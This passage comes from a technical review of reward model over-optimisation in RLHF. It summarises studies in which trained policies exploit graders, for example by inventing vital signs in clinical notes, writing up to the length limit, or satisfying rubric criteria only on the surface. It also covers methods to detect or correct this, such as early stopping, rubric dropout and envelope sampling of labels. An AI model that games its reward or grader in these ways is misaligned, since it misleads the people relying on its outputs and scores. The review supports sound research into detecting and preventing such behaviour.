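The constant $a$ describes the early gain, and $b$ describes how quickly over-optimisation sets in. Each method has its own constants. Best-of-$n$ sampling peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and reinforcement learning at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = 2$, a KL of 4, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

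Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their curves peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times didn't. The company could not train a reward model of this kind from 200 labels. Its grader is usable only because it starts from a capable language model.

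Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same scores, so the safe KL differs between the two methods. For a given KL, the reference score was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty gave no better trade-off than stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" considers four explanations for the gap between proxy and reference scores. The first is random error. If true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances $V$ and $E$, each extra point of proxy score brings $V/(V+E)$ points of true reward on average. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. This kind of error can slow the rise in true reward but can't reverse it. The paper attributes the fall in true reward mainly to a second cause: the policy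 produces answers unlike any in the training data, where patterns such as "longer answers are better" no longer hold. Third, a proxy can reward a feature that accompanies quality without causing it, which would look much like random error in the paper's reward curves. Finally, a capable policy could deliberately manipulate the proxy, but the paper considers its models too weak for that.

### How far a given number of labels can take a policy

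Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing formula for data. In their model, each output's true reward is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that uses $M$ comparisons and stays within a KL of $K$ can then gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt.

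The first limit applies because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't be very selective. The second applies because $M$ labelled comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs and, in this model, provide no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ outputs, and the best of that many normal draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ standard deviations above the mean.

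With $p = 1$, the ceiling is 3.5 standard deviations for 200 comparisons and 4.6 for 20,000, so a hundred times as many labels raises it by only about a third. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, which gives about 5 for 200 comparisons. A larger budget risks over-optimisation for little possible gain.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference judge and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest reference score from best-of-$n$ sampling followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. The fit for $\log M$ was almost as good, at 0.990, while $\sqrt{M}$ reached only 0.803. They added comparisons by adding prompts, at 300 comparisons each, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more labels from that of more varied prompts. The experiment also only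 selected or reweighted existing answers, and reinforcement learning uses KL so differently that the budget of 5 would be a poor guide to the length of a training run.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty may not limit the damage if the proxy's errors are sometimes enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for heavy-tailed scores, where the probability of a score above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. They show that a policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy in KL divergence.

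Their construction takes the outputs that score above some threshold $t$ and raises their combined probability to $c/t$, for a constant $c$. Those outputs then add at least about $c$ to the average score. As $t$ grows, the policy changes a smaller and smaller share of its outputs, and the KL divergence shrinks to zero. Suppose the starting policy exceeds any score $t \ge 1$ with probability $1/t^3$, and take $c = 1$:

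| Threshold $t$ | Share of outputs above it, before and after | Gain in average proxy score | KL divergence | Largest gain at that KL if scores were normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% → 10% | 1.34 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.0001% → 1% | 1.48 | 0.082 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000001% → 0.1% | 1.50 | 0.013 | 0.14 |

The last column uses a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. In the bottom row, 99.9% of outputs come from the old distribution, so true quality hardly changes unless it is also heavy-tailed. A larger $c$ would raise the proxy score further, and KL would again barely increase.

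Scores between 0 and 1 rule this out, so the company's grader is safe from this failure. It is still vulnerable to rare outputs with inflated scores, which caused damage earlier even with a maximum score of 0.5. Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models and concluded that both were probably light-tailed. One model's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous, but its scores for 16,000 text samples from a chat model looked approximately normal. A search for text with an extreme reward found only text with a modest reward. That text was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 units of KL and increase the average reward by about 0.02.

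Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper bound. True quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so at least one of these conditions probably failed there. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent of true quality.

Kwa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality. It is exact for outputs whose true quality is more than one standard deviation from the mean, but for the mediocre outputs in between it has random errors with a standard deviation twice that of true quality. The highest scores therefore go almost entirely to mediocre outputs with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues calculate that as selection becomes stricter, the true quality of the selected outputs falls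 back to the mean. It should instead approach one standard deviation above the mean, because the best of the mediocre outputs need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Even so, true quality would have no such ceiling if the errors were independent of it.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

A natural remedy is to label the new policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and continue optimising. Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to predict that covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds would raise the final score by $b\,d\log k$. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four.

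In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters, repeating nearly every setup with eight random seeds. In each round, a reference judge with 7 billion parameters compared the latest policy's answers for each of 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these comparisons, then optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

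In the first round, the reference score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive score even at that divergence. The gap between proxy and reference scores narrowed with each round, but most setups gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Pooling the labels from every round worked best. Using only the latest round's labels also did much better than the first round had, even though it used no more labels. Part of the benefit must therefore come from labelling the current policy's outputs, not just from having more data.

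The starting point for each round mattered too. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable, even though it throws away the previous round's progress. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average reference score never got above zero in the third or fourth. Averaging the old and new weights let the mean score recover steadily, but it stayed below the score from restarting, and the worst runs didn't recover. This doesn't quite contradict Gao and colleagues' prediction, which assumes short rounds. Wolf and colleagues ran every round to its full length, so a policy that continued could start well past its peak.

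### Rubric exploitation

Over-optimisation also affects graders that check explicit criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference judge was the panel of three frontier models described earlier.

The main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only criteria that the training grader credits now but didn't credit 25 steps earlier. It is the share of these criteria, weighted by points, that all three panel members reject. Suppose a clinical note gains credit for its follow-up plan, worth 3 points, and its vital signs, worth 2. If the vital signs are the only criterion that all three members reject, the rate is 2/5, or 40%.

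| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, the panel rejected most of what the weak grader scored as progress. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in medicine. On HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 applied physicians' rubrics, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger grader kept nearly all of its gain.

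The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was similar for both and barely changed during training. Both graders gave full credit for partly met criteria, treated implied content as stated, and accepted answers that were merely on topic. Calibration labels from the starting policy might therefore show which kinds of mistake a grader makes, though they would badly underestimate how often it will make them later. But an AI model sorted the mistakes into these broad categories, so new variants could have appeared within them.

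Training with a stronger grader didn't fix what the rubrics left out. The panel of three models preferred the policy trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of prompts when it compared medical answers using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or avoiding something undesirable.

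The instructions for judging without a rubric may have exaggerated the reversal. The models were told to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. Still, the company's grader has the same weakness if its rubric lists what a note should contain but doesn't penalise inventing that content.

### When to stop

If quality rises before it falls, the company could keep the checkpoint where quality peaked. The training grader can't identify that checkpoint, because its score was highest at or near the end of every run. The panel can, but this requires three frontier models to check every criterion at every checkpoint.

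*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a cheaper signal that uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, the developer puts the rubric in the policy's instructions and samples ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The policy then computes the average log-probability per token of each answer twice, once with the rubric in its instructions and once without. The signal is

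$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, rubric})\big].$$

If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, $\Delta$ is $\log 0.4 - \log 0.5 = -0.22$. A value near zero means the policy would write much the same answer without seeing the rubric.

The signal works because the policy can already satisfy most criteria when it is shown them. In medicine, the panel gave even the untrained model 0.75 out of 1 when the model had the rubric, a higher score than any trained policy got without it. Real improvement makes the policy's ordinary answers more like the ones it writes with the rubric. Answers that merely exploit the grader don't resemble those, so $\Delta$ stops rising.

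In the four main runs, the correlation between $\Delta$ and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak grader, the medical checkpoint with the highest $\Delta$ scored at most 0.13% below the best panel score across three policy sizes. The checkpoint with the highest training reward scored 0.45% to 1.81% below the best, so stopping at the right time improved the panel score only slightly. The signal can't detect anything the rubric omits, because the answers it treats as good follow the same rubric. Each setup had only one training run.

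Early stopping doesn't help if training never improves true quality. In a legal-reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 scored outputs, while the true reward stayed near zero. The proxy rewarded surface features, mainly length, and the policy learned to write up to the token limit.

### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* tries to slow over-optimisation by changing the target at every training step. It removes a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria and scores the outputs on the rest. Outputs in the same GRPO group share the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. Evaluation still uses the full rubric.

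Suppose one note leads its group by 10 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being removed, the first note loses its whole lead half the time, and the second loses its whole lead about once in a thousand times. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than broad improvement. The paper presents this as a motivation, not an established mechanism.

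The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. They tested the policies on separate benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's reference score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In science, the reference score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. The table gives reference scores averaged over steps 400 to 600, next to each policy's peak score without dropout.

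| Policy and subject | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Peak without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout made the decline smaller but didn't stop it. In every row, the peak score without dropout was higher than the late average with dropout, so stopping at that peak would have produced a better policy. Dropout is more useful when nobody can tell where the peak is. Removing too many criteria also hurt performance, as in medicine, where dropping 60% of them gave a late score of 27.7%.

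The medical gains may be mostly noise. Nearly every setup had a single run, but the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout had two. They scored 26.2% and 23.1%, and the lower score is almost the same as without dropout. The science gains at 8B are more convincing because they are about twice as large as the difference between those two runs. Dropping similar criteria together raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but this comparison uses the weaker of the two 4B medical runs.

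### Whether a judge's bias could cause the divergence

These results depend on the reference judge, which might be biased. *Rubric Dropout* argues that a fixed bias would only shift the reference curve by a constant, so it couldn't make that curve fall while the proxy curve rises. This is true if the judge makes the same error on every answer, but most known biases, such as a preference for lists or for length, depend on the answer. Training changes the answers, so the effect of such a bias on the average score can change even if the judge stays the same.

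Suppose the policy learns to write lists, but the true quality of its answers stays the same. The training judge adds 0.3 to the score of any answer with a list, and the reference judge subtracts 0.2.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with lists | 10% | 90% |
| True quality | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Training judge's average | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Reference judge's average | 0.48 | 0.32 |

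The reference curve falls while the other rises, although neither judge has changed and the answers are no worse. The reference curve would fall even if true quality had risen by 0.1. The paper acknowledges that its test can't rule out a reference judge whose errors change with the policy.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested such fixed rules in real training. They added a constant bonus to an AI judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight setups, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the scores with and without it diverged. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and earlier for features that already tended to appear in good answers. It never began in the other two setups, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced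 those features too rarely to have much chance of discovering the bonus.

In those experiments the bias was in the training judge. A biased reference judge could explain the falling curve in *Rubric Dropout* only if it penalised something that training encouraged, such as length or a rigid template. This is possible, but the answers themselves indicate a real decline. Late in training without dropout, every science answer reached the length limit, and the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar rise and fall on HealthBench with a different judge.

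For science, people would need to check only about 80 independent verdicts from the peak and 80 from step 600 to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 21 points. Detecting the 3-point fall in medicine would take more than 3,000 verdicts from each.

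## Choosing which outputs receive true labels

Suppose the company can pay physicians to label 100 notes, and will then train a policy on the corrected grader. As in the earlier example, 2% of the starting policy's notes contain invented vital signs, and the grader overrates them, giving them 0.9 and all others 0.6. The labels can reveal this error only if some of the labelled notes contain it, and that depends on where the notes come from:

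| Source of the 100 notes | Expected number with invented vital signs |
|---|---|
| Starting policy, at random | 2 |
| Starting policy, favouring notes the grader is unsure about | 0.5 |
| Policy optimised on the uncorrected grader, $\beta = 10$ | 29 |
| Envelope distribution | 50 |

Labelling the most uncertain cases works worst here, although it is the usual advice when labels are scarce. A common measure of uncertainty for a score $p$ is $2\min(p, 1-p)$, which is 0.8 for a score of 0.6 and 0.2 for a score of 0.9. The notes with invented vital signs score 0.9 and the others score 0.6, so sampling in proportion to uncertainty picks each note with invented vital signs a quarter as often as any other. Those high scores are wrong, and training favours the notes that receive them.

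To use the third source, the company trains a throwaway policy on the uncorrected grader, labels the notes it writes, corrects the grader, and then restarts training from the original model. This is one round of the iterated reward model training described earlier. It can miss cases where the grader underrates good notes, because the throwaway policy learns to stop writing them.

Envelope sampling, the method that Dandapanthula and colleagues propose, also starts from the throwaway policy but gives more weight to the outputs that this policy rarely produces. (The 50 in the table treats each kind of note as a single output.)

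### The regret bound

Let $\rho$ be the distribution that the labelled outputs come from, $h$ the true reward and $r$ the corrected proxy. Regret, as before, is how far the policy trained on $r$ falls short of the one trained on $h$. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2} \times \underbrace{\max_{t,\,x} \frac{\pi_{r_t}(x)}{\rho(x)}}_{\text{coverage factor}} \times \underbrace{\text{Var}_\rho(h - r)}_{\text{recalibration error}}, \qquad r_t = (1-t)\,r + t\,h.$$

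The recalibration error is the variance of the error that remains after the correction, measured on outputs from $\rho$. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability under a policy and its probability of being labelled, across all policies on the path from the one the company gets ($t=0$) to the one it wants ($t=1$). If a note has a 30% probability under one of these policies but only a 0.01% probability under $\rho$, the factor is at least 3,000, and a small error on the labelled notes guarantees very little.

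The proof starts from an exact formula for the regret,

$$\beta \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\text{Var}_{\pi_{r_t}}(h-r)\,dt.$$

The variance under each $\pi_{r_t}$ is at most the coverage factor times the variance under $\rho$, and the integral of $1-t$ is $\frac{1}{2}$.

### The envelope distribution

Nobody can compute the coverage factor in advance, because it depends on $h$. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore consider a whole set $\mathcal{F}$ of rewards that might turn out to be the true one or the corrected one. For each output, they take the highest probability that training on any reward in the set could give it, then rescale these values to sum to one:

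$$\bar\pi(x) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \pi_f(x), \qquad \rho^*(x) = \frac{\bar\pi(x)}{\sum_y \bar\pi(y)}.$$

Suppose there are three outputs, and training could lead to any of three policies:

| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Policy 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Policy 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Highest probability | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Envelope | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

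When outputs are sampled for labelling from the envelope, no policy gives any output more than twice its probability of being labelled. Labelling the three outputs equally often would raise that worst case to 2.4, and sampling from Policy 1 would raise it to 8. No distribution can get below 2, because the largest ratio $\bar\pi(x)/\rho(x)$ is at least the average ratio under $\rho$, which is the sum of each output's highest probability under any policy, $0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2$.

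To get a usable formula, they assume that both the true reward and the corrected proxy lie close to the original proxy $j$. Each must equal $j + u$, where the standard deviation of $u$ over outputs of the throwaway policy $\pi_j$ is at most $M$, and the gap between its largest and smallest values is at most $S$. For an output with probability $s = \pi_j(x)$, this gives

$$\bar\pi(x) = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,e^{-\beta\sigma(s)}}, \qquad \sigma(s) = \min\left\{\frac{M}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},\; S\right\}.$$

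An output is most probable when only its reward rises, by the largest amount the two limits allow. The formula requires only the output's probability under $\pi_j$, which the company can get directly from the model.

Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption typically can't be verified. Checking it would require true labels on the outputs of $\pi_j$, and the company is still deciding whether to buy those. The assumption is also least plausible when the grader is badly wrong about some notes, which is when correction is most needed. The envelope also minimises only the coverage factor. The recalibration error depends on $\rho$ too, and spreading labels over many unusual notes could make the correction less accurate.

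### The rejection sampler

The formula can be rewritten as $\bar\pi(x) = s \cdot w(s)$, where the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)\,e^{-\beta\sigma(s)}}$$

lies between 1 and $e^{\beta S}$ and is larger for rarer outputs. The company can therefore sample from the envelope as follows:

1. Train a policy $\pi_j$ on the uncorrected proxy.
2. Sample an output from it and compute the output's probability $s$.
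3. Keep the output with probability $e^{-\beta S}\,w(s)$, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until there are enough outputs to label.

For example, if $\beta S = 5$ and $M$ is at least half of $S$, the sampler keeps about 1% of outputs with $s = 0.5$, about 6% of those with $s = 0.1$, and about 87% of those with $s = 0.001$.

Discarded outputs use computation but no labels, though the computation can become prohibitive if $\beta S$ is large and a few outputs dominate. In one simulation with only five possible outputs, the sampler would have needed about 240,000 samples for each one it kept. The alternative is to train the policy further with a bonus of $\frac{1}{\beta}\log w(s)$ added to the proxy, which in theory gives the envelope exactly. Dandapanthula and colleagues confirmed this in small simulated settings but haven't shown that it works at scale for language models.

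### How many labels it takes to find rare errors

The paper's main result on label counts uses the earlier model of rare outputs with inflated scores. It has one good output and $K$ bad ones whose probabilities sum to $\epsilon$. Each label corrects only one output's score, so the company has to find all $K$ bad outputs.

Any sampling method needs on the order of $K \log K$ labels to find all $K$ bad outputs, because the last few take the longest to find. The envelope achieves this order if the optimisation pressure is high enough. Sampling from the starting policy takes about $1/\epsilon$ times as many labels. For example, if 100 bad outputs have a total probability of 1%, finding them all takes about 52,000 labels on average from the starting policy, but about 520 from an envelope that gives all 101 outputs the same probability.

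Neither number is a forecast for clinical notes. A rewritten rubric can correct thousands of notes after a single example, so the company needs to find every kind of error, not every bad note. But the envelope also gives extra weight to outputs that are rare but harmless. In a simulation with four bad outputs, 16 labels were enough to remove over 90% of the regret when there was one good output, but it took up to 64 when there were 13. A language model can write far more than 13 harmless notes.

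The same simulation shows when labeling the throwaway policy's outputs isn't enough. The proxy gave the four bad outputs scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, so the policy trained on it concentrated on the first. Labels from that policy corrected only one of the four errors, and regret stayed above 3.4, compared with about 4.0 before any correction. With 64 envelope labels, regret fell below 0.2. However, the simulation set $M$ and $S$ using the true rewards, which a company wouldn't have.

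### Eight labels for a clinical grader

In the clinical experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write notes and Qwen3-8B grade their completeness. The reference judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, labelled eight notes, and another AI model rewrote the grader's rubric to fix its disagreements with those labels. The researchers did this once with notes from the starting policy and once with notes from the envelope, then trained a policy on each corrected grader with DPO. The table gives results after 128 updates, averaged over three repetitions, with 95% intervals for the first row.

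| | Untrained model | Labels from starting policy | Labels from envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% (4.7–42.2%) | 1.0% (0.0–4.2%) |
| Quality, from the reference judge | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Completeness, from the original grader | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

If 1.6% of notes contain three or more invented vital signs, a random set of eight has only a 12% chance of including at least one such note. The rubrics based on the starting policy's notes discouraged unsupported claims, but only by capping or reducing the score for the affected section. The rubrics based on envelope notes gave the lowest score for any invented number.

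The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers reran the training twice with the first repetition's rubrics, stopping after 64 updates. Severe fabrication appeared in 15 of 128 notes with the starting-policy rubric and 10 of 128 with the envelope rubric, compared with 13 of 64 and 0 of 64 in that repetition's original run. The envelope rubric again led to less severe fabrication in a single run with older models and 1,600 notes per policy, where the rates were 17.4% with the starting-policy rubric and 0.2% with the envelope rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 was both the reference judge and the rubric editor in that run.

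The experiment also gives little reason to prefer the envelope to the throwaway policy it starts from. After 64 updates, severe fabrication appeared in 29 of 192 notes when the labeled notes came from the starting policy, 4 when they came from the envelope, and 1 when they came directly from the throwaway policy. The last two sets of 24 labeled notes had 17 in common, because the researchers tuned $S$ so that the sampler would keep about 80% of what it drew.

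In that tuning, $S$ ranged from 2 to 256 and $M$ was 1. Since all the scores lie between 0 and 1, even $S = 2$ allows every possible true reward, so the closeness assumption holds automatically. But the best coverage factor equals the acceptance rate times $e^{\beta S}$. At $\beta = 10$ that is at least $0.8\,e^{20}$, or about 390 million, so the regret bound guarantees nothing about the experiment.

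### Labels for a sycophantic judge

The earlier trivia experiment fits the theory better because each question has only two answers. Optimising against the judge that rewarded agreement had raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Dandapanthula and colleagues replaced the judge's score with the true label for every labelled answer, then repeated the optimisation.

| Source of labels | Error after 256 labels | Draws needed to label all 116 answers |
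|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33.5% | More than 14,000 |
| Policy optimised on the uncorrected judge | 4.8% | About 1,055 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | About 450 |

The starting policy needed about 32 times as many draws as the envelope, which matches $1/\epsilon$ for an error rate $\epsilon$ of 3.1%. These counts include repeated draws of answers that already had labels, which would not need labelling again. With 58 different answers labelled, the error was 36.9% for the starting policy and 19.4% for the envelope. Once all 116 had labels, the choice of source made no difference. For clinical notes, the number of draws is a better guide to how many labels are needed, because two sampled notes are almost never identical and each would need its own label.

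### Rubrics from excellent answers

High-scoring outputs can also come from a stronger model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, first calculate which of a proxy's errors matter most. They rank the starting policy's outputs from 0 to 1 by proxy score and by true quality. If $g(u)$ is the true rank of the output with proxy rank $u$, the optimised policy's average true rank is

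$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,\frac{\beta e^{\beta u}}{e^\beta - 1}\,du.$$

At $\beta = 10$, a perfect proxy gives an average of 0.90. Reversing the order of the worse half of outputs barely changes the average, but reversing the better half lowers it to 0.60.

One method refines rubrics by comparing excellent answers. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric for each prompt, and the rubric is used to score a pool of answers from strong models. GPT-4.1 then looks for what distinguishes the two highest-scoring answers and adds it as a criterion. In one example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied, and the refined rubric required the answer to call for urgent imaging, which only one of them had done.

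Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on these rubrics and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B. The judge was again GPT-4.1, which had also written the rubrics. On health questions, the trained model's win rate was 21.7% with the initial rubrics, 22.4% with rubrics refined by comparing one pair of good answers, 26.5% with one pair of excellent answers, and 34.4% with four pairs of varied excellent answers. The refined rubrics also delayed over-optimisation. Refinement raised the rubrics' agreement with the judge on pairs of strong answers from 40.3% to 47.9%, counting ties as errors. The score on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, rose less, from 0.300 to 0.351.

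This method wouldn't necessarily help with invented vital signs. The weight $e^{\beta u}$ depends on an output's proxy rank, so the errors that matter most include bad outputs with high scores. Comparing two excellent notes improves the ranking of good notes, but it doesn't train the proxy to penalise invented vital signs if neither note contains any. The company would need to include some of its own policy's highest-scoring notes in the comparisons.

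### Active preference labelling

Active learning chooses to label the examples that should teach the model the most. Several recent studies use it to choose pairs of answers for preference training, and their results conflict. AI models supplied the labels in all of these studies.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that picks the prompts where the policy is most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in the policy's implied reward. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, the method did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help Gemma-2B, a fragile model, keep its general abilities. In one harmlessness test, Gemma-2B's average benchmark score fell by 9.6 points with random pairs and was unchanged with chosen ones, though the random runs varied widely.

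*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs of answers from 30 models. The table shows four of these methods, with the average gain on four benchmarks after DPO and the accuracy gain of a reward model trained on the same pairs.

| Pairs chosen | Gain after DPO | Gain in reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
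| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model's answer over a 0.6-billion one's | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Choosing uncertain pairs hurt when the pairs trained the policy directly, probably because two similar answers give it little to learn from, but it didn't hurt the reward model. The method in the last row needs no labels because it assumes that the larger model's answer is better, so a high gain after DPO isn't evidence that a method uses its labels well. The reward model column is closer to the company's problem, and the largest-gap pairs did best there.

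*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction in labels. Its method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary training on 200,000. A reward model that estimates its own uncertainty guides the choice of pairs to label. But the method also updates the policy and the reward model after every 64 labels, while the ordinary method labels only the starting policy's answers, so the choice of pairs explains only part of the gain. The paper's figure of a thousandfold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation.

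In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) change how the policy generates the pairs. For some pairs, one answer comes from a version of the policy pushed further from its starting point and the other from a version pulled back towards it. They prove that training on the preference loss then moves the policy, to a first approximation, in the direction that improves the true objective. In repeated rounds of DPO, the method cut labelling and computing costs by over 40%.

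All these studies used thousands of labels to train a model, which is a different task from using 100 labels to correct a capable grader. The experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy are more relevant to the company, and both support labelling the outputs that become common under optimisation.

### Averages from skewed labels

Labels chosen to expose errors can't directly show how good the policy is. Suppose 2% of the starting policy's notes score above 0.95. The company labels 50 of those and 50 others, and physicians accept 10 of the first group and 36 of the second. The raw acceptance rate is 46%, but the high-scoring notes make up half of the sample and only 2% of the policy's output. Weighting each group by its true share gives

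$$0.02 \times \tfrac{10}{50} + 0.98 \times \tfrac{36}{50} = 0.71.$$

*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) describes the correction as an extra source of variance. The 50 ordinary notes now determine almost the whole estimate, so its 95% margin of error is 12 points, compared with 9 for 100 random labels.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine such weights with proxy scores. Each of $N$ outputs receives a label with a known probability $q_i$, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

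$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(S_i + \frac{\xi_i}{q_i}\,(Y_i - S_i)\right).$$

Let $q_i$ be the probability that output $i$ receives a label, and let $\xi_i$ be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Each output is weighted by $\xi_i/q_i$, so one with a 1% chance of a label has a weight of 100 if it is labeled. These weights average to one, which makes the estimate unbiased. Every $q_i$ must be above zero, because no weight can make up for outputs that never receive labels. Equal probabilities give prediction-powered inference, but the best choice is to make $q_i$ proportional to the typical size of the proxy's error on output $i$.

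Suppose the company has 10,000 notes and 200 labels, and physicians accept 70% of the notes. The grader's typical error is 0.2 on four-fifths of the 10,000 notes and 0.5 on the rest. Labelling notes at random gives a margin of error of 4.0 points, and labelling in proportion to the typical error narrows it to 3.7. If the company mixes up the two groups' typical errors, the margin widens to 5.2. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) also warns that poor uncertainty scores make these estimates noisy. That warning applies here because the company's grader is confident about its worst mistakes.

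The company shouldn't automatically apply the weights when it corrects the grader. It chose notes with invented vital signs because training makes them common, but weighting the labels to match the starting policy would bring those notes back to 2% of the total. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) also found that leaving the skew uncorrected can help when a large neural network learns from little data.

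Envelope samples are also hard to weight. The weights depend on the ratio between a whole note's probabilities under two policies, which varies so much that a few notes would dominate the average. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) warns that a poor choice of weights can greatly increase the number of labels needed. It is simpler for the company to correct the grader with the skewed labels and estimate each policy's acceptance rate from a separate random sample from that policy.

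## Estimating step scores from final outcomes

Each label in the previous sections covers a whole output. To score the individual steps of a solution, a developer can pay people to judge each one, have a model finish the solution many times from each step and count the correct answers, or use final outcomes to train a reward model whose score splits into step scores.

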